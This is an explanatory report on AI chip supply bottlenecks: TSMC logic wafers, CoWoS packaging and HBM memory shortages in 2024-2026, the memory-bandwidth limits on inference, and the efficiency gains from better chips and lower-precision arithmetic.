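An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Different factories make the two parts, and a packaging line then joins them. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips. In 2024 and 2025, packaging and memory were the scarcest. By the second half of 2026, factories also could not make enough logic dies.

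### From design to delivery

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design AI chips but rely on other companies, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to manufacture them. TSMC makes the logic dies on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. Its machines print the circuits layer by layer, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns. TSMC then tests the dies and cuts the wafer apart. According to Epoch AI, a wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies, and typically 50 to 85% work. Larger dies fail more often because each is more likely to contain a defect.

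SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM and ship it to TSMC. TSMC uses a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) to place the dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring. If packaging fails, TSMC has to discard the attached dies and memory too. Server makers then mount the finished chips on circuit boards and add ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling.

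Epoch AI estimates that TSMC starts making the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships. The wafers are finished about ten weeks before shipping, and packaging starts about eight weeks before, when the memory must also be available. So even with spare capacity at every step, a decision to make more wafers adds no chips for about four months, and building the servers takes more time.

The scarcest input sets the output:

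finished chips = the smallest of the numbers that the dies, the memory and the packaging lines each allow

Suppose there are enough dies for 1.2 million chips, enough memory for 1 million and enough packaging for 900,000. Manufacturers can then finish 900,000 chips, and making more dies would only add to a stockpile.

### How much of each input AI chips use

Epoch AI estimated that chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's 2025 supply of advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of leading-edge logic production. A more detailed version of the calculation gives 87% of packaging, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. "Leading-edge" here covers TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. These are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and 3-nanometre is the newer one.

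No company publishes these shares, so Epoch AI had to work them out from chip sales. It estimated how many chips each company sold, mostly by dividing revenue by an estimated price, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then converted chips into wafers:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

For example, if a wafer has dies for 30 chips, 70% of the dies work and 95% of packages succeed, each wafer gives about 20 finished chips, so a million chips take about 50,000 wafers. The calculation for packaging is similar but starts from the size of the interposer. Epoch AI measured HBM in dollars because that is how public figures report the size of the market.

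Epoch AI estimated the total supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3-nanometre wafers, and assuming that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's total. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used a figure from industry analysts. It gave each uncertain number a range and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random values from those ranges.

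The table uses the more detailed version. The last column shows how many more AI chips could have been made in 2025 if these four designers had received all the rest of the supply.

| Input | Used by the four designers | World supply | Share | Possible increase in AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | about 380,000 wafers | 3.8 million wafers | 10% | 900% |
| Advanced packaging | about 560,000 wafers | 645,000 wafers | 87% | 15% |
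| HBM | $31.5 billion | $35 billion | 90% | 11% |

The four designers used more packaging wafers than logic wafers. Their share of leading-edge logic wafers was small because the world produced about six times as many of these as packaging wafers, and most of the logic wafers went into phones, PCs and other products.

These estimates are uncertain, partly because revenue is only a rough guide to the number of chips sold, especially when a company is selling two generations at once. Epoch AI also had to guess how much of AMD's inventory was AI chips, with a range of 15 to 70%, and it left out parts that Google and Amazon had stockpiled, so their estimated shares are probably too low. Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. The research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, against Epoch AI's 69%, and SemiAnalysis counted 4 to 12% fewer 3-nanometre wafers than Epoch AI did.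 Errors of this size would not change the contrast between logic and the other two inputs.

AI chip designers bought such a high share of HBM and CoWoS that there was little left to take from other buyers. But the high share doesn't prove that either input was scarce. AI chips are the main use for both, so their designers would buy most of the supply even in a glut.

Factories can be busy even when AI chips are a small share of their output. In October 2025, TSMC described its capacity for both AI wafers and packaging as very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. In January 2026, the company called its own wafer supply, rather than electricity, the main bottleneck for AI, as summarised in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC could make more AI dies only by building capacity or making fewer chips for other customers.

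### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the tightest input through 2024. The table shows the four designers' share of each quarter's supply.

| Quarter | Packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, which eased that shortage. Meanwhile, each chip needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 for the H100. The HBM share was low in late 2024 partly because Chinese companies stockpiled memory before US export controls took effect.

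Epoch AI has less confidence in these quarterly figures than in its annual ones, because they depend on when manufacturers used each part. For packaging in the first quarter of 2025, many simulations put demand above the total supply, which is impossible. But the shift from packaging to memory is large enough to be real, and it fits reports that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year.

### How the spare logic capacity ran out

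In principle, TSMC could have kept moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI. But Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers more than doubled their use of leading-edge wafers, from about 180,000 in 2024 to 380,000 in 2025. If their use kept doubling every year while total supply grew 25% a year, their share of these wafers would rise from 10% in 2025 to 26% in 2027 and 41% in 2028.

The newest factories are under even more pressure. Most of Nvidia's 2025 chips used TSMC's 5-nanometre family, but newer designs such as Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 use 3-nanometre dies. The world produced about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more of them than all four AI chip designers together. Making all of that year's AI chips on 3-nanometre wafers would have used 27% of the supply, and making twice as many would have used more than half.

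AI data centres also need more general-purpose processors (CPUs), because AI agents spend part of their time running conventional software. TSMC makes most of these too, with the same leading-edge processes it uses for AI chips. Morgan Stanley expects this demand to raise AMD's use of TSMC's packaging in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

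Chip makers have less and less phone-chip capacity to switch to AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and server processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones only 21%, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. If revenue is a fair guide to wafers, moving half of the phone capacity to high-performance computing would have raised high-performance output by about 15%. Phone makers are also not giving up their wafers easily, as TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% that quarter.

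TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed shortages of both chip packaging and advanced wafers in July 2026. He said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). When an analyst asked whether demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers exceeded supply by more than 30 to 50%, Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap very big.

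Wei welcomed a competing packaging technology from Intel, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers. He would have little reason to do so if TSMC had spare packaging capacity. This suggests the shortage is real, although a supplier has some reason to stress scarcity, since it supports prices.

Trade reports from the same months agree. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and other designers were still short of both wafers and packaging. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that the shortage continued and that Nvidia and Apple still received most of TSMC's advanced capacity. Amazon's chip division had received more 3-nanometre wafers.

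### Packaging capacity by year

TSMC's packaging capacity has grown about fivefold in two years and could nearly quadruple again by 2028.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–130,000 |
| 2027 (forecast) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 |

The figures up to 2025 come from analysts' estimates that Epoch AI collected. Those estimates range from 90,000 to 110,000 for 2026, but AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), citing a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000. It is also the source for the planned 2028 figure. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). Using 130,000 for 2026, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in both 2025 and 2026, and would grow 1.5-fold in 2027 and 1.3-fold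 in 2028.

The number of chips will grow more slowly than the number of wafers because packages are getting larger. A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 860 square millimetres at once. TSMC now makes packages five times that area and is developing versions 9 and 14 times that area. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size and five of the largest. But a larger package holds more dies and memory, so the computing power per wafer need not fall.

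### Why expansion takes so long

Packaging could grow this fast partly because it is cheap compared with making logic dies. TSMC planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 70 to 80% going to advanced logic processes. Packaging, testing and several smaller items combined were to receive 10 to 20%, or $6 billion to $13 billion.

Chip makers have to wait for equipment even to add packaging lines. Chen reported in July that delivery took at least seven to nine months and that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them. Wei said machines for testing chips were also scarce. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans. By October he was describing equipment supply as tight, but said TSMC had planned for this with its suppliers.

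Logic chips depend on a chain of suppliers with few alternatives at each step. TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge wafers and depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, as Epoch AI notes. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced plans to expand its EUV capacity for 2028. Chip companies that want many more of these machines before then can't buy them from another supplier.

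TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, prepare the factories and reach high output. Adding capacity for an existing process is quicker. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, and planned to start production there in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half later. In Arizona, TSMC had finished the building for its second factory by October 2026 but didn't expect production until the third quarter of 2027, because it still had to install the equipment.

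To increase output sooner, TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre wafers, shifting work between factories and trying to get more wafers from existing machines. These methods help within months, but TSMC can convert each machine only once, and every conversion reduces its output of 5-nanometre wafers, which are also used for AI chips.

### The fear of building too much

Chip makers could usually build factories faster than they do, but they are cautious because they have to spend most of the money before a factory sells anything, and demand may fall before they earn it back. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and its owner writes off the cost over five years, or $4 billion a year. If demand collapses after two years, the owner still has $12 billion to recover from a factory with too few orders. Demand for phones and PCs, for example, fell in 2022 and 2023 after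 the pandemic boom, and chip makers had to run some of their new factories well below capacity.

Customers' forecasts don't remove this risk, because each customer plans to win a large share of the market. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If three companies each expect to supply half of the market, for example, their forecasts add up to 150% of actual demand.

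TSMC therefore makes its own forecast. It checks whether its customers' data centres are actually being built, to make sure its chips will be used in servers rather than stored. By October it had sent teams to the United States to inspect construction and power supply.

TSMC also has more reason to build too little than too much. It pays for idle factories if it overbuilds, whereas most customers have to wait if it underbuilds, because few other companies can make their chips. TSMC also raises prices less than the shortage would allow. Wei said that he did not want to drive customers out of the market with sudden increases, and joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%. This restraint helps customers, but it means that TSMC earns less from each extra wafer and has less reason to risk overbuilding.

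### How much new capacity is coming?

There is good evidence that the shortage is now attracting investment. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, though Wei attributed part of the increase to higher equipment prices. It has nearly 20 factories under construction and plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years. It expects to more than double its annual output of 2-nanometre wafers in 2027. TSMC's long-standing practice was to stop adding capacity for a process once it had reached its target, but it is now building more 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

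*TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that outside packaging firms are also expanding, and AsiaAI.FYI names Amkor and UMC as alternatives for Nvidia and the cloud companies. TSMC is also in talks with TeraFab, a chip-making project started by Tesla and SpaceX, about using its capacity. Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory.

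Buyers can afford to pay for faster expansion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise in packaging prices. Epoch AI estimates that packaging accounted for $8.3 billion of the $52 billion it cost to make the four designers' chips in 2025, so a 20% increase would have raised the total by only about 3%. Customers can also take on some of the risk of overbuilding by paying in advance or committing to buy. Nvidia has said it orders early to secure parts with long delivery times. But a factory lasts longer than most orders, so TSMC still bears much of the risk.

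Investment in chip making is still growing more slowly than investment in data centres. Analysts' average forecast for TSMC's capital spending in 2027 was $75 billion, about 21% more than in 2026, and the highest forecast 张 mentions was $90 billion, or 45% more. Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to grow 42%. The two don't have to grow at the same rate, since hyperscalers also pay for buildings and increasingly expensive memory. But if TSMC's customers spend that much, TSMC's plans may not be enough to end the shortage.

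TSMC seems unsure whether the gap between supply and demand will narrow. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that on an October call TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, gives a less definite account of the same call, in which Wei said the gap was still large but he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded.

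## Why is memory a bottleneck, and why is it in short supply?

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies it with numbers. An Nvidia H100 has to do about 300 operations with every byte it fetches from memory to use its full arithmetic speed. Training involves more operations per byte than that, but generating text often involves fewer. Chip designers have responded by attaching more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to each processor, and since 2025 the three companies that make most of it have not kept up with demand.

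### Operations per byte

An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and its memory can deliver 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second. The chip can therefore do about 295 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte.

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* works out the same ratio for a matrix multiplication. Suppose B tokens, each a vector of D numbers, go through a matrix with D rows and F columns. The chip does 2BDF operations. At two bytes per number, it reads 2BD bytes of vectors and 2DF bytes of parameters, and writes 2BF bytes of results:

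operations per byte = BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

In Llama 3.1 405B's training, a typical sequence had 8,192 tokens and the network's width was 16,384. Multiplying such a sequence by a square matrix of that width takes 4,096 operations per byte, 14 times what the H100 needs. Even with the matrix split among eight chips, as in Meta's layout, the ratio is about 1,500.

Generating text is different because the model needs each token before it can compute the next. With B = 1, the ratio falls to about 1, because the chip does only one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte parameter it fetches. An H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of parameters in Llama 3 8B, but only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. One user can therefore get at most about 210 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic units are.

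Actual speeds are lower still. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user at a time. An H100 achieved only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while Nvidia's L4 achieved 81%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but ran only about 3.7 times as fast. For small models serving single users, faster memory therefore helps less than the simple calculation suggests.

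### Sharing each read among many users

Companies that serve models to the public avoid much of this waste by batching, or generating text for many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter it reads for all of them. With about 295 users, an H100 would in principle be busy all the time.

Batching does not help with reading the KV cache. This cache holds numbers called keys and values, which the model stores for every earlier token in the text and uses for attention. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of it for every new token.

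Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips takes to read a prompt and write an answer with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The rack can process all 8,000 tokens of a user's prompt together, which takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic. To write a 1,000-token answer, it has to read the 500-gigabyte model from memory once for each token, which takes 868 milliseconds in total, whether it is serving one user or several hundred. Reading the KV cache adds about half a millisecond per user.

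Epoch AI estimates that arithmetic becomes the limit again at about 870 users per rack, provided the software processes some users' prompts while writing other users' answers. Memory is therefore not always the bottleneck for a busy provider with short requests. But these calculations assume peak speeds. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that real systems reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth, though the second figure also includes delays from communication between chips.

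### Has arithmetic outrun memory?

According to *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold over 20 years. The bandwidth of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, rose only 100-fold, and that of the links between chips 30-fold. To run at full speed, a processor must therefore do about 600 times as many operations on each byte it fetches from memory as it did 20 years earlier. Computer scientists have called this gap between processor and memory speed the memory wall since 1995.

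Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, expect the gap to keep growing. The last few generations of AI chips do not show it growing, at least in 16-bit arithmetic. The table combines specifications from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* with figures for Google's TPU v7 from Yuan and Long's *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026).

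| Chip | HBM | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte needed (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 206 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 281 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 281 |
| TPU v7 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 313 |

Links between chips have also nearly kept pace with arithmetic speed. NVLink's bandwidth doubled between the H100 and the GB200, while 16-bit speed rose about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of all installed AI chips is growing 4.1-fold a year and their total arithmetic speed 3.4-fold.

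Memory kept up because designers used newer HBM and more of it. According to Ma and Patterson, the H100 has five stacks of HBM and Nvidia's next generation has eight. This increase is a large part of why HBM became scarce.

Designers could instead store the model in SRAM, a very fast memory on the logic die, but SRAM takes up far more space per byte. Groq's chip has only 230 megabytes of it. Yuan and Long calculate that the model DeepSeek-R1, which takes up about 400 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, would need around 1,700 such chips. Groq and Cerebras both designed chips that relied on SRAM alone, but Ma and Patterson note that both later had to add external DRAM.

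### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM consists of DRAM dies stacked on top of one another, up to 16 in the newest generations. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the dies and connect them to a base die at the bottom. HBM is fast mainly because it has so many connections. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, has 1,024 data pins that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits a second:

1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 gigabytes per second

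HBM4, the generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) introduced in 2026, has 2,048 data pins and delivers about 2,000 gigabytes a second. A module of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in servers, can run at a similar speed per pin but has only 64 data pins, so it delivers 51 gigabytes a second. HBM needs advanced packaging because ordinary circuit boards have no room for so many wires.

A gigabyte of HBM also uses much more of a silicon wafer than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. HBM dies are larger for the same capacity, and manufacturers lose some of them in stacking and testing, according to a seminar talk by Jeongdong Choe of the research firm TechInsights (reported in 박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식*). One bad die can ruin a whole stack. If each die has a 1% chance of failing, 11% of 12-die stacks and 15% of 16-die stacks fail.

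Micron says that HBM3E, the generation in most current AI chips, uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. At that ratio, each extra gigabyte of HBM means three fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, and the memory in a single B300 uses as much wafer area as the DRAM for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Manufacturers used to meet rising demand by fitting more memory on each wafer, but this has become harder. According to Ma and Patterson, the capacity of a DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years, but the fourfold increase that began in 2014 will take more than ten. Making more memory now requires more wafers, and therefore more factories.

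### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $12 billion on HBM for their AI chips in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026). Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI estimated these shares by multiplying each component's estimated cost by the number of chips produced. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the share was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. If every component's cost is wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. The rise is still likely real, because newer chips carry much more memory and any price error would probably affect both quarters in the same direction.

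These figures end before the largest price increases. TrendForce, which tracks the contract prices that large buyers pay, repeatedly raised its forecasts. It first expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It raised this forecast to 18–23% in October (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, TrendForce, 2025) and to 45–50% by late November (*DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply*, SemiMedia, 2025). For the first quarter of 2026, it raised its forecast from 55–60% to 90–95% (*1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs*, TrendForce, 2026).

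TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecasts that price growth will slow to 13 to 18% in the third quarter of 2026. Together, the three forecasts imply that prices more than tripled in a year, even without counting the second quarter.

Expensive ordinary DRAM also makes HBM more expensive. In October 2025, TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. A manufacturer would then earn less from using a wafer for HBM than for DDR5, unless chip designers paid more for HBM. This probably explains TrendForce's forecast, reported in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (NewMaxx, 2026), that HBM contract prices will be several times higher in 2027.

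Buyers have tried to secure supply years ahead. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker, sold its entire 2026 output in advance. In October 2026, the company said long-term agreements already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and their lithography machines (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

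TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) says that several American cloud companies have multi-year contracts that limit how much suppliers can charge them. Companies without such contracts have to compete for the remaining supply. OpenAI alone reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, though it could buy far less.

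### Phones, PCs and cars

CSIS expects data centres to take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, leaving the rest for every other industry. By July, TrendForce found that PC and smartphone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, which was one reason price increases slowed.

Some products have become more expensive and others are no longer sold. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, links soaring graphics card prices to the tight supply of DRAM. According to Yuan and Long, Apple stopped selling its Mac Studio desktop with 128, 256 or 512 gigabytes of memory, leaving 96 gigabytes as the maximum. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes hoarding by traders and large manufacturers, which makes a shortage worse while it lasts and can make demand look higher than it is.

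So far, the evidence that the memory shortage affects cars is mostly a warning of what could happen. In June 2026, a coalition of American trade associations, including those for carmakers, medical device manufacturers and telecoms companies, asked the Trump administration to act on the shortage. Uko (2026), in *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*, reports that it could raise prices in all three industries.

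### How long will the shortage last?

SK Hynix said in October 2026 that the shortage could last through 2030. Dan Kim, chief strategy officer of TechInsights, told the seminar in September that it would last much longer than the few quarters some people expected. He gave three reasons: AI demand is growing fast, new factories take more than three years, and HBM uses so many wafers. He also thought memory's usual boom-and-bust cycle had weakened, because AI companies had started to make a profit and would keep buying.

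Other analysts expect an earlier end to the shortage. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, considers 2028 the likely turning point, when many new factories start production. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' fear that the market could swing to oversupply. Howell (2026) raises the same risk in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, written for CSIS.

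Memory was oversupplied as recently as early 2023, when the industry had 31 weeks of unsold stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Memory makers tend to expand when prices are high, so their new factories open at about the same time and prices collapse. No maker can keep its price up by itself, because DRAM from different makers is largely interchangeable.

Memory makers, like TSMC, have a reason to stress scarcity, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80%. Kim was speaking at an event to promote state support for the chip industry, which Samsung and SK Hynix executives attended.

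SK Hynix is spending more cautiously than its forecast would suggest. It plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, but that is less than half of one quarter's operating profit. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from a one-off investment gain. The company may fear a glut, or it may just be unable to spend more usefully until it has buildings for its machines. Investors seem doubtful too, since SK Hynix's shares in late October were down by just over half from their mid-year peak.

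There is strong evidence that the memory shortage will last until at least 2027, because supply until then depends mostly on which factories companies have already started to build. A forecast for 2030 depends on future AI spending, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

### New factories

CSIS puts the cost of a new memory factory at $15 billion to $20 billion. All three large manufacturers are bringing new factories into operation, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), but a factory takes time to reach full output. In *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, CSIS does not expect SK Hynix's planned facilities in South Korea and the United States to relieve the shortage before late 2027. Samsung is investing $34 billion in HBM. Castellano (2026) argues in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* that the real danger may be a glut when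 such factories start production.

The largest planned expansions will come too late to ease the present shortage. Samsung and SK Hynix intend to spend 800 trillion won, or about $600 billion, on four memory factories in southwestern South Korea. The government announced the project in June 2026 and aims to prepare the industrial site within five years. Even if the companies start building before the site is finished, much of the output may not arrive until the 2030s.

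Chinese manufacturers are also expanding quickly. Kim estimates that CXMT has about 30% of the Chinese DRAM market and almost none of the North American one, though it is looking for American customers. Choe expects CXMT to add mostly ordinary DRAM for now rather than HBM. If this lowered the price of ordinary memory, Samsung and SK Hynix would have more reason to use their wafers for HBM, which could help AI chip makers. American companies would first have to decide whether to buy Chinese DRAM. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) describes this as a choice between short-term needs and longer-term considerations.

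The supply of HBM limits production of China's own AI chips even more, because American export controls restrict how much HBM China can buy from abroad. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before a new round of controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

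### What scarce memory does to AI

The shortage of HBM is a bigger problem than its price. Higher memory prices make AI chips more expensive, but probably not enough to stop companies from buying them. If HBM had cost twice as much in 2025, the four designers' component costs would have risen by about $32 billion, or roughly 60%. Hyperscalers invested $416 billion that year, so paying the whole increase would have added less than 8% to their spending.

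Scarce memory also makes large models harder to serve. Storing a trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter takes at least seven H100s or two B300s. Mixture-of-experts models have to keep every expert in memory. DeepSeek-R1, for example, stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token.

Such a model also needs many more users to keep its chips busy. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, so each expert receives, on average, 1/32 of the tokens in a batch. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 needs 148 users to stay busy with an ordinary model with 4-bit parameters, but would need about 4,700 with DeepSeek-R1. A server with eight H100s doesn't have enough memory for that many users' caches, and its utilisation was about 0.6%. DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 GPUs and achieved 20 to 25% utilisation.

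This gives large providers a great advantage. Yuan and Long estimate that generating a million tokens with DeepSeek-R1 costs about $21 on a single server at a comfortable reading speed, and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 GPUs. They argue for a commercial chip aimed at small users, so they had a reason to choose a comparison that makes the single server look bad. They acknowledge that the single server's cost falls to about $9 if users accept slower answers.

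Long texts also take up a lot of memory. At 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes per user, so reading the caches of about 110 users takes as long as reading the whole model. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Part of this fortyfold drop comes from the extra arithmetic needed to process longer prompts. Still, a provider short of memory has good reason to charge more for long texts or limit their length, which particularly affects coding agents working with large amounts of code.

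Memory is less of a bottleneck for pre-training, which processes thousands of tokens at once. Developers can also shard the optimiser state across many chips when memory is short. Memory limits reinforcement learning more, because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, as it does for users.

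## Can better chips and algorithms make up for scarce compute?

A developer that can't get enough chips can still make progress if each chip does more arithmetic or if training needs less arithmetic. Chips have improved steadily but slowly. Algorithms seem to have improved faster, though estimates vary widely and some of the gains may depend on having more compute.

### More compute per dollar

The computation a dollar buys on leading AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year, according to Epoch AI. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for only about a sixth of the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

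Some comparisons show much faster improvement. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. That is a doubling every year and a half. The rate is probably so high because the comparison counts the H100's speed with shorter numbers, which the P100 handled less well.

When chips are scarce, their price matters less than how much computing power manufacturers can get from a fixed supply of parts. Speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, but newer chips also use more parts. A B300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 and 3.6 times as much high-bandwidth memory. If the supply of memory is the limit, making B300s instead of H100s yields less total computing power, although the extra memory per chip helps with inference.

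### Shorter numbers

Chips store numbers as strings of bits. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip, and memory can deliver more numbers per second. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about four times as fast, and going from 32 to 4 makes it about eight times as fast.

Developers can't keep reducing the number of bits per number for much longer. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and sees little or no room to go below 4 bits.

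Even 8-bit training takes some care. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, explains that 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so the software has to rescale each group of numbers until the largest one fits. A single unusually large number can then push the small ones in its group towards zero. DeepSeek limited this effect by using small groups, such as 128 activations at a time.

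The second problem is that adding up the products introduces errors. Nvidia's H800, which DeepSeek used, kept only about 14 bits of precision in these sums. In a test with 4,096 terms per sum, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. It also kept attention and several other sensitive operations at higher precision.

In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. Making up for a 0.25% higher loss takes about 5% more compute, according to the relationship between loss and compute that Charles and colleagues measured in their DiLoCo experiments. That increase is small compared with the gain from arithmetic that can be up to twice as fast.

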